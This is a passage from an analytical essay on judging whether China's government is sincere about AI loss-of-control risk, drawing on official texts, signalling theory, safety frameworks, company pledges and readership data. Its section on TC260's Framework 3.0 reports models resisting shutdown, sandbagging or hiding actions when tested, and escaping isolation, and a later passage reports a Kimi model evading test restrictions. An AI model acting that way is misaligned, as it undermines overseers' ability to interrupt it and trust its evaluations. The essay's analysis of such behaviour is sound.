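Qing Yuan states the danger directly, includes no sceptic and blames nobody for the models' behaviour, whereas Zhong Yan in July reported other people's fears, gave the opposing view and blamed American policy. Qing Yuan also does not mention OpenAI, which suggests that embarrassing the United States was not the main aim.

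The sentence also helps Qing Yuan argue for supporting the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body set up in Shanghai in 2026, on the grounds that such risks cross borders and no country can handle them alone. The author could believe the warning and also find it useful.

The article's requests are less striking than its warning. Besides the passage already published in July, Qing Yuan calls for shared tools to detect deepfakes and trace software flaws, red lines that AI must not cross, and computing power and training for developing countries. Qing Yuan also suggests that countries that distrust each other begin with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of these proposals would do much about a model with its own goals. The article omits Zhong Yan's specific limits on agents and does not call for anyone to slow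 down.

### What the November article shows about policy

Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. According to the essay, other readers may take it as only the journal's own view, not a change in policy.

Sheehan's claim depends on what counts as authoritative. *People's Daily* is at least as authoritative as *Qiushi*, and Zeng warned in a January interview there (人民日报, 2026) that haste could lead human society into a danger from which it would never recover (万劫不复). His wording was about as strong as Qing Yuan's, and he also advised slowing down, but readers knew they were reading one scientist's opinion. The 2023 Bletchley Park declaration, which China joined, is more authoritative than any journal article, but many governments negotiated it and it did not mention human survival. Sheehan is therefore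 probably right if he means the journal's unattributed voice, since no earlier text covered here combines language this strong with a rank this high.

The sceptical reading doesn't contradict him, because a journal can use unprecedented language without the government changing its policy. The article supports the sceptics on policy. Qing Yuan quotes Xi on opportunities, challenges and the need to keep AI safe and controllable, but doesn't attribute the sentence about survival to Xi or any party document. The part of the article that most resembles policy had already appeared in July.

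The same issue of *Qiushi* carried a different kind of essay in the same column, "Focus on AI" (关注人工智能). In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (2026), the philosopher Zhou Guoping describes AI as a machine made by people, not a new species. He sees no clear sign that it will become conscious, and he advises readers to do what they love and let AI be impressive. Zhou and Qing Yuan don't strictly contradict each other, because an AI without consciousness could still pursue a harmful goal, as Zhong Yan's paperclip example shows. But Zhou presents AI as a helpful tool with limits, and someone who read only his essay would be much calmer about it. The editors were evidently not using the column to promote a single view.

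Zhou repeatedly uses the first person, writing that he "leans towards" one position in a debate, while Qing Yuan never uses it. This suggests that Zhou's essay is personal opinion and that Qing Yuan's may be more than that, though any author can adopt an impersonal style.

The article's timing is also ambiguous. It appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and this was its regular mid-November issue, so the date itself is not a signal, but the editors could have chosen the subject with the meeting in mind.

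The article was a poor guide to what the American side announced afterwards. jacquesthibs reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described agreement that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting was short and added little detail. Qing Yuan had listed military AI among the subjects on which mistrust was blocking progress, and had recommended starting with disaster relief. If the leadership was preparing readers for an agreement on military AI, it did not do so through this article.

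The November article is good evidence that the party's theory journal now allows an author to describe AI as a possible threat to human survival. That matters to Chinese researchers who are unsure what they may write. The article is weaker evidence that Xi or the Politburo shares the fear, and almost no evidence that China will restrict its own developers. The evidence would be stronger if the words about survival appeared in a leader's speech, a central party document or a *People's Daily* editorial. More pen-name articles repeating the sentence would add much less.

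### When nobody knows who the author is

A text's rank depends on who wrote it, and readers often have to guess who is behind a pen name. Some pen names are well established, such as Zhong Sheng (钟声), which sounds like a phrase for "the voice of China". *People's Daily* has used it for commentaries on foreign affairs for many years, so readers can compare each new commentary with dozens of earlier ones and with what the government did after they appeared.

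The names Zhong Yan (钟言) and Qing Yuan (青原) are harder to identify. Neither text gives the author's employer, although *Red Flag Manuscript* gave Yang's, which suggests that they are pen names. "Zhong Yan" could also be a pun on "China's words", but Zhong is an ordinary surname, and many real names can be read as puns.

Confirming that a name is a pen name does not establish who uses it. It might belong to a party department that has senior officials approve its drafts, to two editors at the journal, or to a professor who was asked for an article. The sentence about survival would be significant if it came from the party department, and much less so if it came from the professor. The ranking of Qing Yuan's article as quasi-authoritative is a judgement based on the journal and the style, and it could easily be one step too high.

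### When an essay is a test

Leaders may want a text's authority to be unclear. An essay under an unfamiliar name lets them see how other officials react to an idea, and they can drop the idea without reversing a policy.

The best-known example comes from the argument over market reform. In early 1991 *Liberation Daily*, the newspaper of Shanghai's party committee, printed four commentaries by "Huangfu Ping" (皇甫平) that called for bolder reform. Publications in Beijing attacked them. The writers had drawn on private remarks by Deng Xiaoping, who had retired from his main posts but was still China's most powerful leader. Deng made the case himself on a tour of southern China in early 1992, and the party adopted his position that year.

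A careful reader in 1991 would have given four commentaries published under an unknown pen name in a city newspaper less weight than the national publications that criticised them, and so would have misjudged which side would win. The writers seem to have acted partly on their own initiative, so it is still hard to say whether Deng was testing an idea or others were using his remarks. If Deng had failed, historians might remember the commentaries as a local mistake.

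The November article could be a test of this kind, but there is no direct evidence that it is. The theory is also hard to disprove, because analysts could say the test succeeded if the language about human survival spreads and failed if it disappears. A useful version would need a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that an authoritative text will repeat the warning within a year.

### When everyone agrees on the words but not on their meaning

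Even when analysts are certain of a text's rank, they can't always rely on it to predict policy. Each year the State Council and the national legislature publish authoritative plans for the laws they intend to work on. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI Law to be submitted to the legislature's standing committee, and several groups of scholars wrote model laws in response. The plan for 2025 dropped the draft and included only a commitment to advance "legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

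A reader trained to notice changes in formulations would conclude that the law had stalled. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, disagreed in essays for *People's Daily* and *Legal Daily*. According to AI Safety in China's summary, she argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints and that the new wording reflected a broader strategy. Under this strategy, the government would add AI provisions to laws it was already revising, such as rules on assisted driving in the Road Traffic Safety Law. It would also issue small, targeted regulations and move towards a comprehensive law later. The newsletter largely accepted her argument and concluded that the law was still possible but not urgent.

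Zhang knows the subject well, but she has a stake in it. She was the lead author of one of the scholars' drafts, which would matter much less if the government had abandoned an AI Law. The editors of *People's Daily* found her explanation acceptable enough to publish. They might have printed it because officials had told them it was correct, or because it made a delay look deliberate.

Neither reading predicts a comprehensive law soon. Both also fit a series of small regulations, which could be the first stage of Zhang's strategy or a replacement for the law. A formal draft would support her explanation, while several more years of plans without one would weaken it. Until then, comparing the wording can show that the government changed its plan, but not why.

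## Comparing what is written with what is done

When a text doesn't show why a government changed its plans, readers can look at what the government does. Its actions are often better evidence than its words because they use up money, time or freedom to act, which a government that only wanted to appear worried about AI would be reluctant to give up.

### Why words can still carry information

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice from the speaker and that someone who did not mean it could make just as easily. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative but becomes vaguer as the interests of speaker and listener diverge.

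Suppose a Chinese ministry knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Foreign governments don't know, and they will restrain their own developers to match the level they believe is correct. The ministry wants them to go 10 points further than the danger warrants, because that would help Chinese companies catch up. If it named an exact figure, it would always be tempted to exaggerate, so foreign governments would not trust the figure.

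In Crawford and Sobel's model, the ministry can credibly tell foreigners only whether the danger is below or above 30. Foreigners who hear "low" assume 15, the middle of the lower range, and those who hear "high" assume 65. When the true level is 30, the ministry wants a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It does best by saying "low" when the level is below 30 and "high" when it is above, so foreigners can believe either word. But if the ministry wanted 25 or more extra points of restraint, it would say "high" whatever the danger, and foreigners would learn nothing.

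Even a sincere ministry may therefore be unable to get foreigners to believe more than a vague official warning. It could be more precise with the State Council, whose interests are closer to its own.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

A costly signal is an act with drawbacks that would make someone who did not mean it less willing to take it. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders tie their hands when they do something that would make backing down later more damaging to them, such as publicly promising to defend an ally. They sink costs when they spend money up front, for example on building up an army, which costs the same whether or not the army ever fights.

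In AI policy, a government would tie its hands by passing a law that bars the release of any model that fails a test for loss of control, especially if outsiders could see when the law was broken. A company would do so by publishing the capabilities at which it will stop training. Sunk costs include paying for a large testing laboratory, delaying a profitable model, and removing useful but dangerous material from training data. The Chinese government may find it harder than an elected one to tie its hands, because censors can limit the embarrassment of a broken promise.

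An action is evidence that a government means what it says only if the action would be less attractive to a government that didn't. Expensive actions don't always meet this condition. China spends heavily on computing power for AI, for example, but it would do that whether or not it feared loss of control.

### How far evidence should move a reader

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, turns this into arithmetic:

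posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if sincere) ÷ P(evidence if positioning)

The prior odds are the odds a reader gave before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds the reader should give afterwards. "Sincere" here means the leadership is worried enough about loss of control to give something up to prevent it. "Positioning" means the leadership raises the subject only for the effect on its audience.

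A hypothetical reader starts out 50% confident that a government is sincere about AI risk rather than positioning itself. A leader then gives a speech on the dangers of AI. The reader thinks a sincere government would arrange such a speech with probability 0.9, and a positioning one with probability 0.8. The odds that the government is sincere become 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125 to 1, which raises the reader's confidence to 53%. The table compares the speech with other evidence, and all the numbers here and in the table are invented.

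| Evidence | If sincere | If positioning | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One speech | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Ten reprints of one line, wrongly counted as ten independent speeches | 0.9 each | 0.8 each | 76% |
| A costly act | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| No costly act | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |

The costly act changes the reader's estimate the most, even though a sincere government would probably not take it. Its absence is also evidence, but much weaker, because many sincere governments would not have acted either. A sceptic who put the chance of sincerity at 20% would raise it only to 50% after the costly act, so two people can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about whether China is sincere.

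Analysts can easily mistake repeated wording in the texts of 2026 for independent evidence. Zhong Yan and Qing Yuan share a passage on keeping AI "under human control", and nearly the same words appear in the government's new safety framework. If all three took the passage from Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech, they add little evidence beyond the speech itself.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. An insincere warning from Xi would have more serious consequences than one from a professor in an interview, because Chinese officials treat the leader's speeches as guidance and ministries might act on a danger he considered imaginary. But in the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers another explanation, which is that Chinese models are now close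 to the best in the world and a country that wants to lead on AI has to engage with other countries' concerns. Xi could have given the speech for either reason, so it is only modest evidence that he believes the risks are real.

### What Chinese measures require

The main measures differ greatly in whom they bind.

| Measure | What it asks for | Who has to follow it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
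| National emergency plan, 2025 | Preparation for AI incidents | Government bodies | Inside the bureaucracy |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Precautions matched to the level of risk | Nobody; it is voluntary | Regulators may use it as a benchmark |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Developers of agents | Guidance from regulators |
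| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | Safety testing and disclosure | The 17 companies that signed | Voluntary |
| CAICT's safety benchmark, February 2026 | Tests that include deception and loss of control | Companies that register | Voluntary |
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 onwards | Registration, content filters and labels | Providers of public services | Removal of products and content |
| "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | Rapid adoption of AI | Ministries and local governments | Inside the bureaucracy |

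### The national emergency plan

The emergency plan lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. It is addressed to officials in China, so the listing is probably not meant as a message to foreigners. Chinese emergency law includes prevention and early detection, so the plan covers these as well as the response to an incident. A government that considered AI harmless would have little reason to include AI incidents in the plan.

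The plan does not require developers to test anything, however, and its term for AI incidents uses the word anquan, which could cover a wave of deepfakes as easily as an AI system that resists control. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued follow-up guidelines for classifying and responding to AI incidents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, they do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. This suggests that officials had familiar problems in mind. Although the plan is good evidence that the state expects serious trouble from AI, it is therefore weak evidence that the state expects loss of control.

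### The safety framework and its 2026 update

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator. The first version treated loss of control as a distant possibility. According to The Straits Times, it could not rule out that future AI might copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 version added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) took that version as a sign of growing concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

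TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that have already disabled or rewritten scripts meant to shut them down. Others performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, when they recognised a test. Models also broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, which resembles the OpenAI incident in July. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model or trust the tests. In the preface, it asks whether self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to foresee and control it.

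These passages are more informative than the borrowed line about human control, because someone had to choose the examples and explain why they matter. They do not show that the committee ranks loss of control above other aims. The framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and lists foreign export controls as a risk to AI safety, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. It was published with a full English translation, so its intended readers clearly include foreigners.

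The safety framework is not mandatory, although regulators may follow it when they oversee companies, as Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law in Beijing, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). An official has also admitted to gaps in testing. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre under the internet regulator, as saying that regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components was urgently needed. Wang's remark is just talk, but it is more believable than praise would be, because an official who only wanted to impress people would be unlikely to volunteer it.

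The regulator may also have its own reasons to publish a framework every year. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued, when the second version came out, that the annual updates keep the regulator influential on AI. A regulator protecting its authority from rival agencies would publish much the same documents as one that feared losing control of AI.

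The May 2026 guidelines on agents are more demanding. They tell developers to improve their ability to intervene when an agent misbehaves, and give users the final say over its decisions. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software flaws. Its place in that list suggests the term refers more to an agent that malfunctions, such as by deleting the wrong files, than to one that pursues its own goals. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* found a similar balance in a report on future standards for agents. Most of the report concerned data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also proposed limits on how independently an agent may act.

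### What companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments. An industry alliance run by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, organised the commitments. The companies promised to look for severe threats by attacking their own models, to disclose what the models can and cannot do, and to take suitable precautions with open-source releases.

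*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares this text with the commitments that AI companies from several countries had made in Seoul that May. Some of the language is identical, but the Seoul signatories also promised to set red lines for dangerous capabilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese text contains no red lines, and a company that promises only to test a model can still release it whatever the test finds.

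Singer thinks the omission may reflect the government's wish not to appear hostile to business. One reason he gives for taking the commitments seriously is that the same alliance drew up a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a foundation for binding rules on algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 commitments could likewise be an early draft of regulation.

A second version, CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), followed in July and added the prevention of risks from the most advanced AI. CAICT said it would help put the promises into practice through disclosure and testing. Three months later, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) pointed out in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was missing from this round, and wrote that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

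A reader called the article "highly misleading" in a comment beneath it. The reader said that the July text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the December promises. Both sides may be right about whether companies kept their word, because they are discussing different promises. A company could honestly report that it had done the model testing called for in the Chinese text without publishing the red lines required by the Seoul commitments.

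At the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese companies had published a policy stating what it would do if a model proved dangerous. American companies had, partly because of legal pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller policies as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and that some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. Chinese companies faced no such deadline at home, so their lack of published policies may reflect what the law required more than what their engineers believed.

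### Published and unpublished tests

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are more informative than promises, because they take skilled people and computing time. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues report that the laboratory used software written by Britain's AI safety institute and studied risks that had received little attention in China, including strategic deception. But the laboratory does not sell any of China's most widely used models, and its tests do not bind the companies that do.

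CAICT's record is more mixed. Its first safety benchmark included the topics "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. But CAICT's May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts. Readers cannot tell whether CAICT never ran the other tests, ran them and found nothing, or found something it preferred not to publish.

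Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from this period in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority, on the grounds that it was unlikely to happen soon. This ranking is probably honest, because an institute trying to look worried would not have ranked the risk that low.

In February 2026, CAICT expanded its work on the subject with a second benchmark, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies can register to have their models assessed. The change would be more significant if CAICT published each company's loss-of-control scores, since a poor score would embarrass a Chinese developer and a ministry that wants the industry to grow.

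DeepSeek documented no safety tests when it released its V3.2 model in late 2025, but an anonymous source has claimed that the company privately checks its models for dangerous capabilities. Private tests, if they happen, would be stronger evidence than published ones that the company is concerned about these risks, because a company has little reason to run a test nobody will see unless it wants to know the result. But an anonymous claim is easy to make, and outsiders can't check this one.

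Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving in the advanced models Concordia monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Those models come from several countries, so the finding is not specific to China.

### What the state enforces and what it rewards

Enforcement of content rules shows how much pressure Chinese regulators can apply when they choose to. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the internet regulator acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. A digest by the law firm Merits & Tree lists the targets as unregistered models, weak content filters, poisoned data and missing labels. The next phase was to cover false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, and neither list includes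 loss of control.

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) notes that one content rule, the requirement to "actively transmit positive energy", was too vague to enforce. Still, the campaign shows that companies would have to comply if Beijing ordered tests for loss of control.

Regulators may find the results of safety tests harder to judge than those of censorship tests. Officials can check whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer by asking it, but a model that detects a safety test may not behave as it otherwise would. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that in both China and the United States, the agencies with authority over AI lack the specialists to evaluate the most advanced models. The American process set up in June 2026 is also voluntary. China's lack of a binding test is therefore some evidence that its government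 gives AI risk low priority, but it also reflects a shortage of specialists that even a worried government would face.

By contrast, the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, promotes rapid adoption. It aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (CAICT, 2026) describes the policy as a flywheel in which innovation and use drive each other, and proposes putting a "safety core" (安全内核) inside it.

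A person can want today's AI used everywhere and still fear the AI of 2035. But the more hospitals, factories and offices depend on agents, the more damage a later halt would do. The targets are also public, numerical and dated, so officials who miss them will have to explain why. Beijing has committed itself more firmly to spreading AI than to restraining it, through what Fearon calls tying hands.

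### When one act has several motives

The main objection to this method is that analysts cannot tell from a burdensome act why a government took it. For example, a government that cared only about political content would require companies to register their models and submit test results, and so would one that also feared loss of control. If each would do so with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who thought it 50% likely that the government feared loss of control stays at 50%, however burdensome registration is. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) support the objection in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, where they report that Chinese regulators concentrate on content rather than loss of control, and that AI laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance.

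Export controls have the same problem. In July 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, possibly including open ones. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that they might make leaking model technology an offence under the National Security Law. Arcesati thought it unclear whether officials feared unsafe models or the loss of Chinese know-how. Protecting know-how seems the better explanation for a limit that applies only to foreigners, since a model that escaped control would be just as dangerous inside China. The research firm Trivium China linked Beijing's willingness to slow releases to a general preference for stability over speed. Controls followed by October, and Concordia AI concluded that they would not end the release of open models.

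Two companies' decisions are more clearly about safety. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run and alter the model, because of its hacking ability, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. The delay could give defenders time to fix software, but it does not remove the risk. Z.ai has admitted that it can't control how people modify the model once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October Concordia AI reported that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, had taken steps to curb the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks. Both companies accepted limits that some customers would dislike. But fear of criminals, or of being blamed for them, is enough to explain these decisions, so they don't show that either company worries a model might act on its own.

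A better test is to look for acts that the other motives explain badly. The 2023 rules on generative AI can be tested this way. They exempt models not offered to the public, which makes sense if the aim is to control what people read. But a model that could deceive its developers or copy itself is dangerous before its release, so a government worried about loss of control would eventually want rules for models still in the laboratory.

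| Act | Why other motives explain it badly | Found in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception and loss of control | Censors need to know what a model tells users, not whether it deceives its developers | Yes, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and in CAICT's voluntary benchmark |
| Official guidance that treats resistance to shutdown as a risk | It has no bearing on political content | Yes, in Framework 3.0, which is voluntary |
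| Binding rules for powerful models used only inside a company | The public never sees what these models write | None known |
| A legal ban on releasing models that fail a loss-of-control test | It would slow an industry the state wants to expand | None known |
| A pause in training because of how a model behaved | It would let competitors get ahead | None known |
| An official report on loss of control in a Chinese model | It would embarrass a national industry | None known |

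The acts found so far are the least demanding in the table. They are still hard to explain as content control, so the objection doesn't account for all the evidence. A wish for international standing explains them better. Shanghai AI Laboratory used British methods and published its results during China's largest international AI conference, as an institute seeking foreign recognition would also do.

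The actions that were not found would require large sacrifices from any government, and few other governments have taken them. An official who agreed with the think tank that loss of control is unlikely soon might sincerely consider them premature. Beijing has had at least one occasion to issue an official report. In August 2026, the British AI Security Institute found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the restrictions of a test environment. A public Chinese investigation of that case would have been informative, because neither censorship nor diplomacy gives Beijing much reason to publicise the case.

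Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) quotes an American analyst who said that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information, often sending diplomats with no technical background. She proposed judging China's seriousness by whether it sends technical experts in future. Sending them would make useful talks possible, but it would commit China to little, and experts are also better than diplomats at learning what the other side knows. In August 2026 a senior foreign ministry official said China was speeding up its research on broader AI legislation, which could provide a stronger sign. Content control would not explain a draft that covered models before release and gave an agency the power to stop one that resists shutdown.

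## What text counts, readership figures and interviews can show

The Chinese government has so far taken few actions that only a government worried about AI risk would take, and close reading covers just a few texts at a time. In the commentaries by Arcesati and Creemers, Creemers outlined China's approach to new technology from four translated documents, including a report on a cabinet meeting about rural development. He may well have been right, but another reader could have picked four others and drawn a different outline. Researchers can gather broader evidence by coding many texts, measuring what Chinese readers read, or interviewing experts privately.

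### Coding a body of texts

Coding means recording answers to the same questions about every text in a collection. A researcher decides which documents to include, then writes rules, such as marking every document that mentions loss of control and every one that recommends a response. Two people often code the same texts separately to check that the rules are clear, and software can do the simpler counting. The results can show how common a subject is, which words appear near each other, and whether either has changed over time.

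Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used software to compare official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. Written Chinese has no spaces, so the software first had to divide the sentences into words, with help from a dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. It then moved a window 15 words long through each collection and recorded which words shared a window. Guo and Zhang scored each pair of words, x and y, like this:

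score = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they only appear together.

| Official texts | Word | Closest partners |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | safety | health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| United States | safety | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
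| China | anquan | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, and that anquan in Chinese AI policy is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order". Their counts are too small to support that. A word that appears once falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" is in only 15 windows of the American texts, which suggests that it appeared there once. The same calculation suggests that "stability" appeared about nine times in the Chinese texts. A stock phrase pairing national anquan with social stability, copied from one regulation to the next, could produce the whole result. "Stability" is also only slightly ahead of "evaluation", an ordinary part of technical testing.

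The broader point that anquan includes political control has better support elsewhere. HRIC (2026), the newsletter of the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes a July 2026 study of Chinese technical standards for generative AI. The standards treat content that departs from party-approved narratives as a security risk.

The choice of documents also affects the result. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares government and company documents from both countries. The government texts came from a policy database and from Concordia AI's 2023 survey of AI safety in China. Because that survey covers safety work, the collection probably contains more about safety than Chinese policy as a whole does. This matters little for finding subjects that both sides could discuss, but it would matter a lot for estimating how much Chinese officials care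 about safety.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports a comparison of more than 40 documents in their original languages. The comparison found that American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged such tests but had not systematically adopted them. Coding documents suits this kind of question because a company's document either describes a test or does not.

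Coding whether a text expresses concern about loss of control is much harder. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control, and that people generally understand it as the opposite of control. One coder might therefore include an agent that deletes the wrong files, while another counts only a system that resists its developers. A yes-or-no count would also score Qing Yuan's warning about human survival the same as the think tank report that named loss of control and gave it medium-to-low priority.

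### How a count can rise when nobody has changed their mind

Even a perfectly coded text count covers only what people publish. HRF warned in July 2026 that a lack of visible opposition to AI in China does not mean the public agrees, and the same is true of experts.

In a hypothetical group of 100 Chinese experts, 50 think that China should develop AI at full speed and 50 think that it should slow down. The second view is politically risky, so only 30% of those who hold it publish an article, compared with 90% of the others. That gives 45 articles for full speed and 15 for slowing down. A foreign reader who counts them will conclude that three-quarters of Chinese experts want full speed, when only half do.

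Now suppose that the authorities lift the limit and 90% of both groups publish. The share of articles in favour of slowing down doubles, although no expert has changed their mind. The last row of the table shows that the share would also double if the limit stayed but 25 experts changed their minds.

| Situation | Experts for slowing down | Articles for full speed | Articles for slowing down | Share for slowing down |
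|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in force | 50 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Limit lifted, same beliefs | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| Limit in force, 25 experts persuaded | 75 | about 22 | about 22 | 50% |

Percentages alone cannot distinguish the last two cases. The number of articles favoring full speed can help, because it stays the same when the limit is lifted but halves when people change their minds. It is only a rough guide, since the total amount of writing on AI grows every year and nobody knows what share of each group publishes.

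If Chinese researchers write more about human survival in 2027, following Qing Yuan's November article in *Qiushi*, some may be newly worried, but others may feel safer saying what they already thought. Similarly, any drop in warnings after the foreign ministry condemned "fear-mongering" in September would not have meant that anyone felt reassured.

A student survey gives some evidence of opinions that published work may leave out. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Surveillance was the AI-related risk that worried the students most, ahead of misinformation and threats to human existence. The Fudan report on superintelligence does not discuss surveillance inside China. Professors may have different worries from students, but the subject evidently concerns people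 at China's best universities.

### What Chinese readers read

Readership figures show which ideas are circulating, including ones that Chinese experts do not put forward under their own names. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, collected 61 articles and discussions from mainland China about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, did the work during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, and published it in the magazine AI Frontiers.

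| Essay | Subject | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Keeping America ahead through a huge state-led AI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | How states might deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| *AI 2027* | A scenario of a race between the United States and China | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
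| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Dario Amodei's account of the main risks of powerful AI | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the articles Duff chose had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Much of the best coverage came from AI Era and Synced, two WeChat accounts with millions of followers each. Discussions of Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had nearly 280,000 views. Duff names the main outlets but gives no search terms or rules for choosing articles, so another researcher could not repeat the search or estimate how many articles it missed.

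Total views also overstate the number of readers, since someone who opens three articles is counted three times. Even a million readers would be only about one in a thousand of China's internet users. Some readers came for reasons other than AI's dangers. A second wave of articles about *Situational Awareness* appeared roughly a year after the essay, when its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was doing well as a hedge fund manager.

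State-affiliated bodies paid little attention. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found nothing else of the kind and infers that the state had no coherent narrative about such AI. That inference was fair in May 2026, though officials who thought a foreign essay important could have circulated it in internal references. By September the foreign ministry was publicly responding to Amodei's next essay.

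In 85% of the articles, the writers took no position on the essay they described. Duff regards the coverage as serious and sympathetic, and the more emotional comments support that. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff. But a neutral summary is also the safest thing to write about a foreign essay, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how many writers agreed.

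Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, yet only 43% of the Chinese articles mention it, and only 18% of those about Amodei's essay do. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of that essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks writers and editors mostly made these cuts themselves, since the originals are freely accessible in China and some articles do discuss the sensitive parts. Readers who knew Amodei only from such articles would have learned about his fear of AI without learning about his fear of China, and may have been surprised when both appeared together in September.

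Duff suggests that the coverage could influence policy, because Sheehan found that journalists and academics bring foreign debates into Chinese regulation. That is plausible, but Duff does not trace any of the four essays to an official decision.

### Asking experts to rank their worries

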